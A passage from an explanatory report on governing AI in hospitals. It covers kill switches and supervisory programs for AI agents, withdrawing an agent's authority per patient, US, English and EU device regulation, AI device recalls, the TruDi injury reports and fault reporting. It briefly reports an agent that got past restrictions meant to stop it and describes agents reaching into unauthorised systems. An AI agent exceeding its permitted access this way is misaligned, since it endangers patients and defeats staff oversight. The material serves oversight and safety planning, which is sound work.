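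A hospital therefore needs to do more than tell an agent to stay out of a system. If UCHealth wants to keep its agents out of ordering, the ordering system itself should block their requests and alert someone to the attempt. The hospital would also have to test that block, because the Medicare agent got past restrictions meant to stop it.

### Planning the shutdown before launch

Health systems have begun to design an AI tool's "kill switch", a control that stops it at once, before they start using the tool. Bruce (2026) reported this in September in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, naming Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health among the leaders who explained why. UCHealth lists an immediate kill switch and full logs of each agent's actions among its safeguards. Emory sends proposals that involve agentic behaviour to a higher level for extra review. There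 is little public evidence of how well any hospital's switch works.

One reason to plan early is that hospitals find it hard to remove technology once people depend on it. Sudipto Srivastava, chief data and analytics officer at Montefiore, a New York health system, told the panel on which Gautney spoke that health organisations are "really good at addition" and "really bad at subtraction". He also worried about who would coordinate several agents running together. If a discharge agent waits for messages from the bed agent, switching off the bed agent can stall the discharge agent.

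Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, suggests that they decide how they will know a tool is failing, who can stop it, what manual work starts immediately, and what must happen before the tool is used again. The company benefits if hospitals worry about AI failures, but these questions are sensible.

The first of these is difficult if the hospital relies on staff to notice. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, said in *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review) that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are too few of them. Some triggers should therefore be automatic. A separate program could pause the bed agent if the agent postponed more than three transfers in ten minutes, or if staff reversed five of its entries in a day.

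The hospital has to decide who may switch off an agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of whether that should be the vendor or the chief information officer. Neither is likely to be on the ward at night. A better rule would let the nurse in charge stop the agent for their own ward, and the duty bed manager stop it for the whole hospital, without asking anyone first. An unnecessary stop would mean some extra telephone calls, while a delayed one could let dozens of wrong changes through. Restarting is less urgent, so the hospital can reserve that decision for a named owner who has found out what went wrong.

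The switch also needs to stop only the intended agent. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, quoted in IT Brew, recommends giving each agent its own identity, with limited access that the owner can revoke. If the bed agent worked through a manager's log-in, the hospital could not shut it out without shutting out the manager too, and its records would not show which of them had closed bed 12.

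The developer of an agent's underlying model may also shut the model off. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that work built on a model could be disrupted overnight if the model became unavailable. Every hospital that relied on the model would lose its agents at the same time, as with any shared cloud service.

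### Half-finished work and who takes it over

Stopping an agent does not cancel what it has already asked other programs to do. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of payment instructions, which may still go through after the agent that sent them has stopped. It also cites August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that an organisation may also need to restrict network access and break the link between the agent and the computers that run its model.

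If the bed manager in the earlier example had stopped the agent at 13:04, staff would have had to deal with each of its actions in a different way.

| Action | State at 13:04 | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|
| Close bed 12 | Done | Look at the bed, then reopen it. |
| Postpone the woman's transfer | Done | Restore the 14:00 transfer. |
| Cancel the porter | Done | Book another one. |
| Send the spare nurse elsewhere | Request sent, but the staffing office has not acted on it | Withdraw the request before she leaves. |
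| Change the man's request to "tomorrow" | Not started | Leave it as it is, but have someone follow his request. |

To produce such a list quickly, the hospital needs a log that records each action before the agent sends it and again when the other program confirms it. The hospital should store the log outside the agent, so that it survives the shutdown and the agent cannot alter it.

Stopping an agent instantly can leave hospital records half-updated. For example, if the agent has released a patient's old bed but has not yet booked the new one, the system shows the patient without a bed. For an ordinary fault, it would be better to block new tasks and let the agent finish any paired changes it has started, which should take seconds. If the agent is reaching into systems it isn't authorized to use, the hospital should cut its access at once and repair the records afterwards.

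When a hospital switches off an AI agent, staff have to do the agent's work. If the agent arranges 240 bed moves a day and a person needs ten minutes for each, the hospital needs 40 hours of work a day, or five people on eight-hour shifts. If the hospital gave those people other jobs when the agent arrived, it can still switch the agent off, but patients will wait. It therefore needs a downtime procedure for the agent as well as for its computers, and enough staff who have practised it. For office work like this, "off" is close to a safe state for a few hours, provided staff know they have to take over.

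### Withdrawing authority as rescue becomes harder

A kill switch removes all of an agent's authority when the agent has gone wrong. Liu and Liu proposed in November 2026 that hospitals should also withdraw an agent's authority for one patient at a time, when it is becoming harder to rescue that patient from a mistake. An agent might then lose authority over a patient's care even if all its actions so far have been acceptable.

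They distinguish between whether staff can undo an action and whether they can still bring the patient back to good care. An agent that deletes a reminder has done something easy to undo, but if nobody notices for a month, the chance to prevent harm may have passed. Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity the recovery margin and divide it into three parts:

- **Biological:** whether the patient's condition still allows treatment to work.
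- **Operational:** whether staff can be reached, and can test and treat the patient, in time.
- **Epistemic:** whether there is enough recent and reliable information to see that something is wrong.

A good value in one part should not make up for a dangerous shortage in another. For example, a patient in stable condition with an available doctor nearby is still at risk if the last blood test is too old to rely on.

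One example is a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much can cause bleeding and too little allows clots to form, so patients need regular tests of how fast their blood clots. The patient is travelling when a test is due. Following rules that a doctor has approved, an agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes its task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may remove the only reminder that the test is still due.

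Liu and Liu would keep the test on a separate list, with a deadline and a named owner, until someone has reviewed the result. A supervising program outside the agent would check the deadline and block further actions when time ran short. Suppose the doctor has allowed ten days for the test and staff need up to five: two to reach the patient, two to get a result and one for a doctor to review it. If no test is arranged by the end of day five, the agent loses its authority to postpone again or change the dose. The insulin pump calls a nurse early for the same reason.

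The agent could still contact the patient and recommend a course of action. The warfarin clinic would receive the patient's history and the outstanding test, and a backup service would be called in if the clinic did not accept them in time. The handover would be complete only when a clinician had understood the case and accepted responsibility for it. Only a person could restore the agent's authority, for a stated purpose and period.

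If the same idea were applied to the bed agent, the agent could not postpone transfers out of the ICU on its own while a deteriorating patient was waiting for a bed there. It would have had to ask a person at 13:02, and the man would probably have had a much shorter wait.

A simple program can check deadlines and missing results without understanding the agent's reasoning, which is the proposal's most practical feature. This design follows the principle of separation, although Liu and Liu warn that the supervisor and the agent can still share faults, such as a failed network. The biological part is much harder to turn into a rule, because no test shows how many days a patient on warfarin has before a serious bleed.

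Agents can also lose authority just when people have the least time to replace them, because help takes longer to arrive on a short-staffed ward and the recovery margin shrinks. A laboratory outage like the one at Synnovis could make test results out of date for hundreds of patients and send all their cases to the same clinic. Liu and Liu say that hospitals should reduce agents' work in advance or add staff to handle such situations, and should not silence the warnings. They also accept that restricting an agent can harm patients who cannot see a clinician in time.

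Liu and Liu's proposal is conceptual, and they report no prospective test of it. They suggest interrupting agents both at random and when the recovery margin is low, then measuring how long clinicians take to accept responsibility and whether they spot the unfinished tasks. Some clinicians would get only the health record, while others would also get the agent's history or a structured summary. A separate comparison with existing safeguards would test whether withdrawing authority prevents missed escalations without creating too many unnecessary ones. Liu and Liu accept that if sufficiently large studies found no such benefit, the framework or the way hospitals had applied it would need rethinking.

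## What American, British and European rules require as proof of safety

Whether a product has to satisfy a regulator depends mostly on what its manufacturer says it is for, which is a poor indicator of how much harm it can do. The manufacturer of an infusion pump has to satisfy a regulator first, while a hospital that uses an AI agent to manage its beds largely decides for itself how much proof of safety it wants. Two invented products from earlier sections illustrate this: a pump whose AI component sets the vasopressor rate for the woman with septic shock, and the energy optimiser that requests airflow for isolation rooms.

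| | AI-controlled infusion pump | AI controller for isolation-room air |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer has to convince FDA before selling it. FDA recommends a safety case. | Nobody has to prove the AI safe. Inspectors can check the room's ventilation. |
| England | The manufacturer has to meet medical device law. NHS standards expect a safety case from the manufacturer and another from the hospital. | Those standards probably do not apply. NHS guidance covers the ventilation itself. |
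| European Union | The manufacturer has to convince an independent assessor under medical device law and, from August 2028, meet the AI Act too. | The AI Act's strictest duties probably do not apply. |

### The pump in the United States

Most new devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Nearly all AI devices have taken this route, which does not require prospective tests on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary infusion pump can use it, but the FDA would probably want a fuller application with clinical data for a pump whose AI component chooses the dose, because that raises new safety questions.

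Infusion pumps are unusual because FDA asks for a safety case. Between 2005 and 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times. In its December 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case, which it calls a "safety assurance case". The case should cover hazards from sources including software, hardware, electricity, the surroundings and how staff use the pump. The earlier claims about the AI-controlled pump's limiter and its response to lost commands would fit this format well.

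The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can try to show safety in another way. It also predates AI-controlled pumps and does not explain what evidence would support a claim about a learned model. The 2023 closed-loop guidance fills only part of that gap.

An AI model may need retraining after the pump goes on sale, and a new application for every update would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their risks. For example, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model twice a year, test each version on 5,000 patient records not used in training, and reject any version that requests excessive doses more often than the previous one. An update that follows the plan needs no new application, but extending the pump's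 use to children would need one.

TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* reports that the FDA finalised non-binding recommendations at the end of 2024 to simplify the approval of AI devices. If a manufacturer's test plan uses records from the same few hospitals for every version of a device, each version can pass and still fail in a hospital with different patients.

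In January 2025 the FDA also released draft guidance on the data and documents that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should submit. Healthcare Brew (2025) still described it as a draft that September. Manufacturers can use it to see what FDA reviewers are likely to ask for, but it would not be legally binding even in final form.

These rules mostly apply to manufacturers. American federal rules don't require anything close to a safety case written by the hospital for the ward where the pump will run. A manufacturer might tell FDA that a nurse will take over within 12 minutes, and a hospital could then buy the pump without checking whether its own nurses can respond that quickly.

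### Two safety cases in England

In England, a pump has to meet British medical device law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Two NHS standards also cover clinical risk from health IT, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that use their products. The 2018 versions of both standards include medical devices.

DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The documents include a hazard log and a safety case report, and the officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management.

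DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the product, such as a hospital. For the AI-controlled pump, the manufacturer might list "nurse does not respond to a handover" as a hazard in its log, with an alarm as the safeguard. The hospital would then have to decide whether the alarm is enough, given its own night shifts, breaks and alarm noise. A manufacturer cannot make this part of the SAM project's ward-level argument alone.

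The standards have weaker legal force than some official advice suggests. NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls DCB0129 "legally required". But in explaining its review of the standards, NHS England says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, meaning they must consider them and need a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since required health bodies to comply with information standards from July 2025, and the duty can extend to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the two standards. For now, a supplier's main reason to comply is commercial, because the NHS expects compliance before adopting a product.

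The review has not yet changed either standard. NHS England announced it in December 2024, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, and held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England has not yet published its response or proposals.

The focus groups all wanted to keep mandatory requirements, which is not surprising because many participants were clinical safety officers or manufacturers who already work with the standards. Their criticisms are more informative. They found gaps in how the standards cover AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after a product goes into use, and they thought the current means of enforcing the standards were insufficient. An English hospital therefore has the clearest duty to examine its own ward, but gets little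 specific help with a model that drifts or changes.

### The pump in the European Union

EU medical device law classifies devices by risk. A pump that measures the patient and adjusts treatment in a closed loop belongs in the highest class, so its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a second set of requirements. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that this definition covers the vast majority of AI medical devices. Manufacturers of high-risk systems will have to show how they manage risk, choose training data, keep logs, monitor the product after sale and make human oversight possible.

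Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice signs of malfunction, and disregard or reverse its output. They must stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. For the vasopressor pump, a button that only stops the drug would not meet that last requirement. The manufacturer would need a fallback mode that keeps the drug running while a nurse takes over.

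Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no maximum time for a nurse to respond, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to work out a limit for each treatment.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that this kind of oversight moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. In its example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule that a specialist considers harmless. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have unnecessary treatment. If she rejects it, she has to justify her decision, and the patient may suffer if the tool was right. Doctors in the simulated ward let through about one unsafe recommendation in six, which supports the claim that oversight is not a failsafe. Article 14 is a sensible requirement for the pump's controls, but meeting it would not show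 that nurses catch most of the pump's errors.

#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets these dates:

| AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, including some critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
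| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Products already on sale get more time. If the manufacturer lawfully sells one pump in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that this depends on when the first unit is sold. Medical device law applies to the pump throughout.

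This exemption gives the manufacturer a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the date of first sale. Whether a publicly owned hospital counts as a public authority may depend on how its country organises healthcare.

Device manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone. The trade association MedTech Europe, in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), complained that industrial AI had been given an exemption but medical devices had not. The Omnibus does let the European Commission waive AI Act requirements that device law already covers equally well. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, so the pump's manufacturer could face different rules again before August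 2028.

### Whether anyone must prove the air controller safe

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company that sells a ventilation optimiser only to save energy can therefore avoid FDA's device rules, even though a fault in the optimiser could spread tuberculosis. If the company advertised the same software as a way to prevent infection, FDA might well treat it as a device, as it does some air cleaners sold for medical use.

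The hospital still has to keep the room safe. Where an authority has adopted ASHRAE's ventilation standard, inspectors can measure the room's pressure and airflow. But they measure on one day, and an optimiser might reduce the airflow only at night or only when a patient lies still. A fixed controller that passes will probably behave the same way a month later, but this is much less safe to assume of a learned controller.

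England is similar. The DCB standards cover systems that provide information for health and care, which an airflow controller does not obviously do. NHS guidance on specialised ventilation, Health Technical Memorandum 03-01, calls for hospitals to check critical systems every year. General health and safety law requires hospitals to protect their patients, but neither the guidance nor the law requires a safety case for the AI.

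The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component "in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". Ventilation is not on the list. The Act's explanation for this category refers to large-scale risks to life and health, which suggests the category covers public networks more than equipment inside one building.

A hospital's own emergency power is harder to classify, because a generator supplies electricity. An AI program that decides when the generator starts could fall within the wording, but one that runs the isolation room's fans probably does not. The rules for this category do not apply until December 2027, so no court has had to decide the question.

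The AI must also be a safety component. In 2026 the European Union narrowed this term to cover AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not qualify on that ground. An energy optimiser fits this exclusion almost exactly.

According to Taylor Wessing, whose reading is based on the political agreement that preceded the final law, an optimisation program could still count if its failure would endanger health. The legal result would then depend on the separation described earlier. The optimiser's failure is dangerous if it can turn down an isolation room's exhaust unchecked, but if a separate pressure switch always restores the exhaust, the supplier can argue that the failure is harmless. That argument depends on the switch working, which the AI Act does not require anyone to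 prove because the switch is a conventional device.

An optimiser built into an air-handling unit might instead come under the EU's machinery law. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main system and directed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has not yet written these requirements, so it is unclear how much a supplier of hospital fans will have to do.

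Organisations that provide or use the optimiser must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the optimiser is high-risk. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, which, according to Cuatrecasas, no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

The hospital is the only party likely to ask for proof that an AI system controlling isolation-room air is safe, and the December 2025 guidance on operational technology is voluntary. A hospital can still make a safety case a condition of purchase, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

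### What recalls reveal about approval

Recalls of AI devices suggest that FDA clearance does not find every fault. Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. They counted each pairing of a recall and a device as one event and found 182 events, about three per recalled device.

| Reason the manufacturer gave | Recall events |
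|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |
| Changes after the device went on sale | 2 |

About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, which Lee, Kramer and colleagues put at roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of AI devices, and they estimate that 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

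The comparison with other devices is also weaker than it looks. FDA cleared many of the AI devices recently, and a device cleared in 2023 could only have had early recalls by November 2024. A group with many new devices will therefore show a high share of early recalls even if it is no less reliable. Lee, Kramer and colleagues acknowledge the limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

A recalled device that contains AI may have failed for a reason unrelated to the AI. An AI model is unlikely to have caused the 27 events involving physical or biochemical hazards, and the categories do not separate wrong predictions from faulty sensors. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the study's figures.

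Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), which covered 903 devices, also found more recalls where information about clinical studies was missing. The two studies probably covered many of the same devices, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

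Neither study proves that testing prevents recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. But the link is plausible, since many of these faults were errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a test on patients could reveal. The 94% of AI devices that were not recalled may not all be safe, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault, and a wrong output can go unnoticed for months, as happened with the theft monitor at Erlanger.

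### The injury reports about TruDi

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. The AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon picks. It gives information to the surgeon and does not move the instruments.

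A Reuters investigation, which Tuoi Tre News published in full as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports to the FDA from before and after AI was added to TruDi. In about three years without AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people by November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

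The rise from under 3 reports a year to about 25 is large enough to justify an investigation, but it does not show that AI caused the injuries. Reuters does not give the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would be about the same. The FDA also warns that its reports can be incomplete, that several can describe the same event, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame.

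Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery have sued. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. The same surgeon performed both operations, and he had been a paid consultant to the company. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and a court order keeps some medical records confidential.

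Engineers would have better evidence if TruDi saved what it displayed during each operation. They could compare the displayed position with scans of the injury, then rerun the same data with the AI features switched off. If the position was wrong only with the AI on, that would be strong evidence against the new software, while an error in both versions would point to the older tracking system or the way staff had set it up.

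Reuters also found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports could include AI faults that nobody recognised as such, so 115 is neither a count of AI failures nor an upper limit.

### Reporting faults after deployment

If a medical device may have caused a death, American hospitals must report it to FDA and the manufacturer. If it may have caused a serious injury, they must report it to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to FDA. These rules partly fix the lack of reporting that kept hospitals using the Therac-25 from learning about one another's accidents. Hospitals still do not have to report a malfunction that injured nobody, although a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt.

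The reporting duty also covers only medical devices. American law excludes hospital administration software from that category, so nobody has to tell the FDA when a theft monitor misses a theft or an agent closes the wrong bed. The duty probably wouldn't cover an optimiser that reduces the airflow in an isolation room either.

ECRI (2026) opened a voluntary channel in August for reporting faults and near misses involving AI in patient care. Staff can report for free and in confidence. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Other hospitals can therefore learn about near misses that no law requires anyone to report. But ECRI cannot compel a manufacturer to hand over its logs, and the number of reports will depend on how willing staff are to send them.

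It published a survey at the same time. Most of the 124 respondents managed quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Eleven people, about 9%, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The survey was small and recorded what respondents believed, so it cannot show how often AI makes mistakes. Several respondents could also have had the same incident in mind. Their job is to know about safety problems, yet 35% were unsure. That is the most important result for a reporting scheme, because staff cannot report errors they can't identify.

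### Investigating a death that may involve AI

A patient on the AI-controlled pump could die even though the pump worked, the nurse followed her training and no alarm sounded. In *Systemic AI Safety*, Macrae (2026) sets out questions that health systems should answer before such a death occurs. The questions, which accompany his paper *What happens when 'AI kills a patient'?*, cover detecting that AI was involved, sharing data, explaining what happened, and deciding who must make improvements.

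Sharing data could be the hardest of these for the pump, because no single organisation would hold all the evidence.

| Evidence | Likely holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Log of readings, requested doses and limiter actions | Hospital or manufacturer | Whether the AI component requested a harmful dose |
| Model version and test results | Manufacturer | Whether a recent update changed the pump's behaviour |
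| Staff rota and alarm times | Hospital | Whether anyone was free to respond |
| Similar reports from elsewhere | Manufacturer or regulator | Whether the fault had occurred before |

Investigators who had only the hospital's evidence would see that a nurse did not change the dose and might blame her. With only the manufacturer's evidence, they might find that the model met its specification and miss that the ward was short of staff. Macrae wants teams with clinical, technical and organisational expertise to examine the whole system, and wants data access agreements to be in place before they are needed.

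His framework is a list of questions, and a hospital still has to answer them and find the funding. Nobody has shown that hospitals using it investigate deaths better. But there is good evidence from real cases that early agreements are needed. Federal officials learned of the error that killed Charlene Murphey only through an anonymous tip. In the TruDi lawsuits, confidentiality now prevents outsiders from checking what the surgeon's records show.

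England has an advantage here because its Health Services Safety Investigations Body can examine the roles of manufacturers and regulators as well as hospitals. It investigates to learn and does not assign blame, which may make nurses more willing to explain what they did.

### How strict the proof should be

Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that FDA require prospective studies, or issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer confirms that the device works. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, also argued for testing on real people in a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025). Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that FDA's traditional approach was inadequate for ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. FDA authorises many of these devices by comparing them with older products that had no AI.

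The case against stricter proof is that patients can also die while they wait for a good device. Suppose 100,000 patients a year would use a new pump that saves one life in every 2,000 patients. Each year of delay would then lead to 50 deaths that the pump would have prevented. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the pump has a hidden fault that kills one patient in 500, and that hospitals would take two years to discover it. Selling the pump at once would then cause an average of 40 deaths from the fault (0.1 × 200 deaths a year × 2 years). A one-year study that was certain to find the fault would prevent those 40 deaths, but the delay would lead to 50 others.

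These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result. If the pump saved only one life in 4,000, a year's delay would lead to 25 deaths and the study would be worthwhile. If better reporting let hospitals find the fault in six months, selling at once would lead to only 10 deaths. The better the reporting after deployment, therefore, the weaker the case for delay. Selling at once is also justified only if the pump has a real benefit, and trials of closed-loop vasopressors have not shown that they save lives.

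Stricter proof doesn't have to mean a long clinical trial for every claim. In a trial the size of ACTiVE, with about 600 patients using the machine, a fault that kills one in 500 would cause about one extra death among more than 200 deaths, too few to detect statistically. Engineers are more likely to find such a fault by sending the pump thousands of false readings and bad commands on a test bench, which might take days. A regulator could require those tests and a sound safety case without delaying the pump by a year. Clinical trials are still necessary to show that the AI component's ordinary doses help patients.

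Regulators that demand more evidence also need people to review it. According to the Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, an FDA unit that assesses AI in medical devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, and two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The US health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as other products and is still recruiting. If the FDA asked for longer safety cases without adding reviewers, manufacturers would wait longer and reviewers might examine each case less closely.

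Language models could help to check the documents, but they are not yet consistent enough to replace a reviewer. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) repeatedly asked 14 commercial services the same questions about whether device documents met particular requirements. Twelve changed at least one verdict, for example from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". Suzuki, whose company built a more consistent alternative, did not test whether the answers were right.

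Clearances that expire would let patients use a device while the manufacturer collects evidence. They suit software that a hospital can switch off without much disruption, but they suit the pump less well. A hospital that has replaced all its pumps and reorganised its night shifts cannot easily go back when the clearance expires, so FDA would have to choose between extending the clearance without the evidence and leaving wards short of pumps. FDA could credibly threaten to let a clearance expire only if hospitals kept enough conventional pumps and enough nurses who can adjust them by hand.
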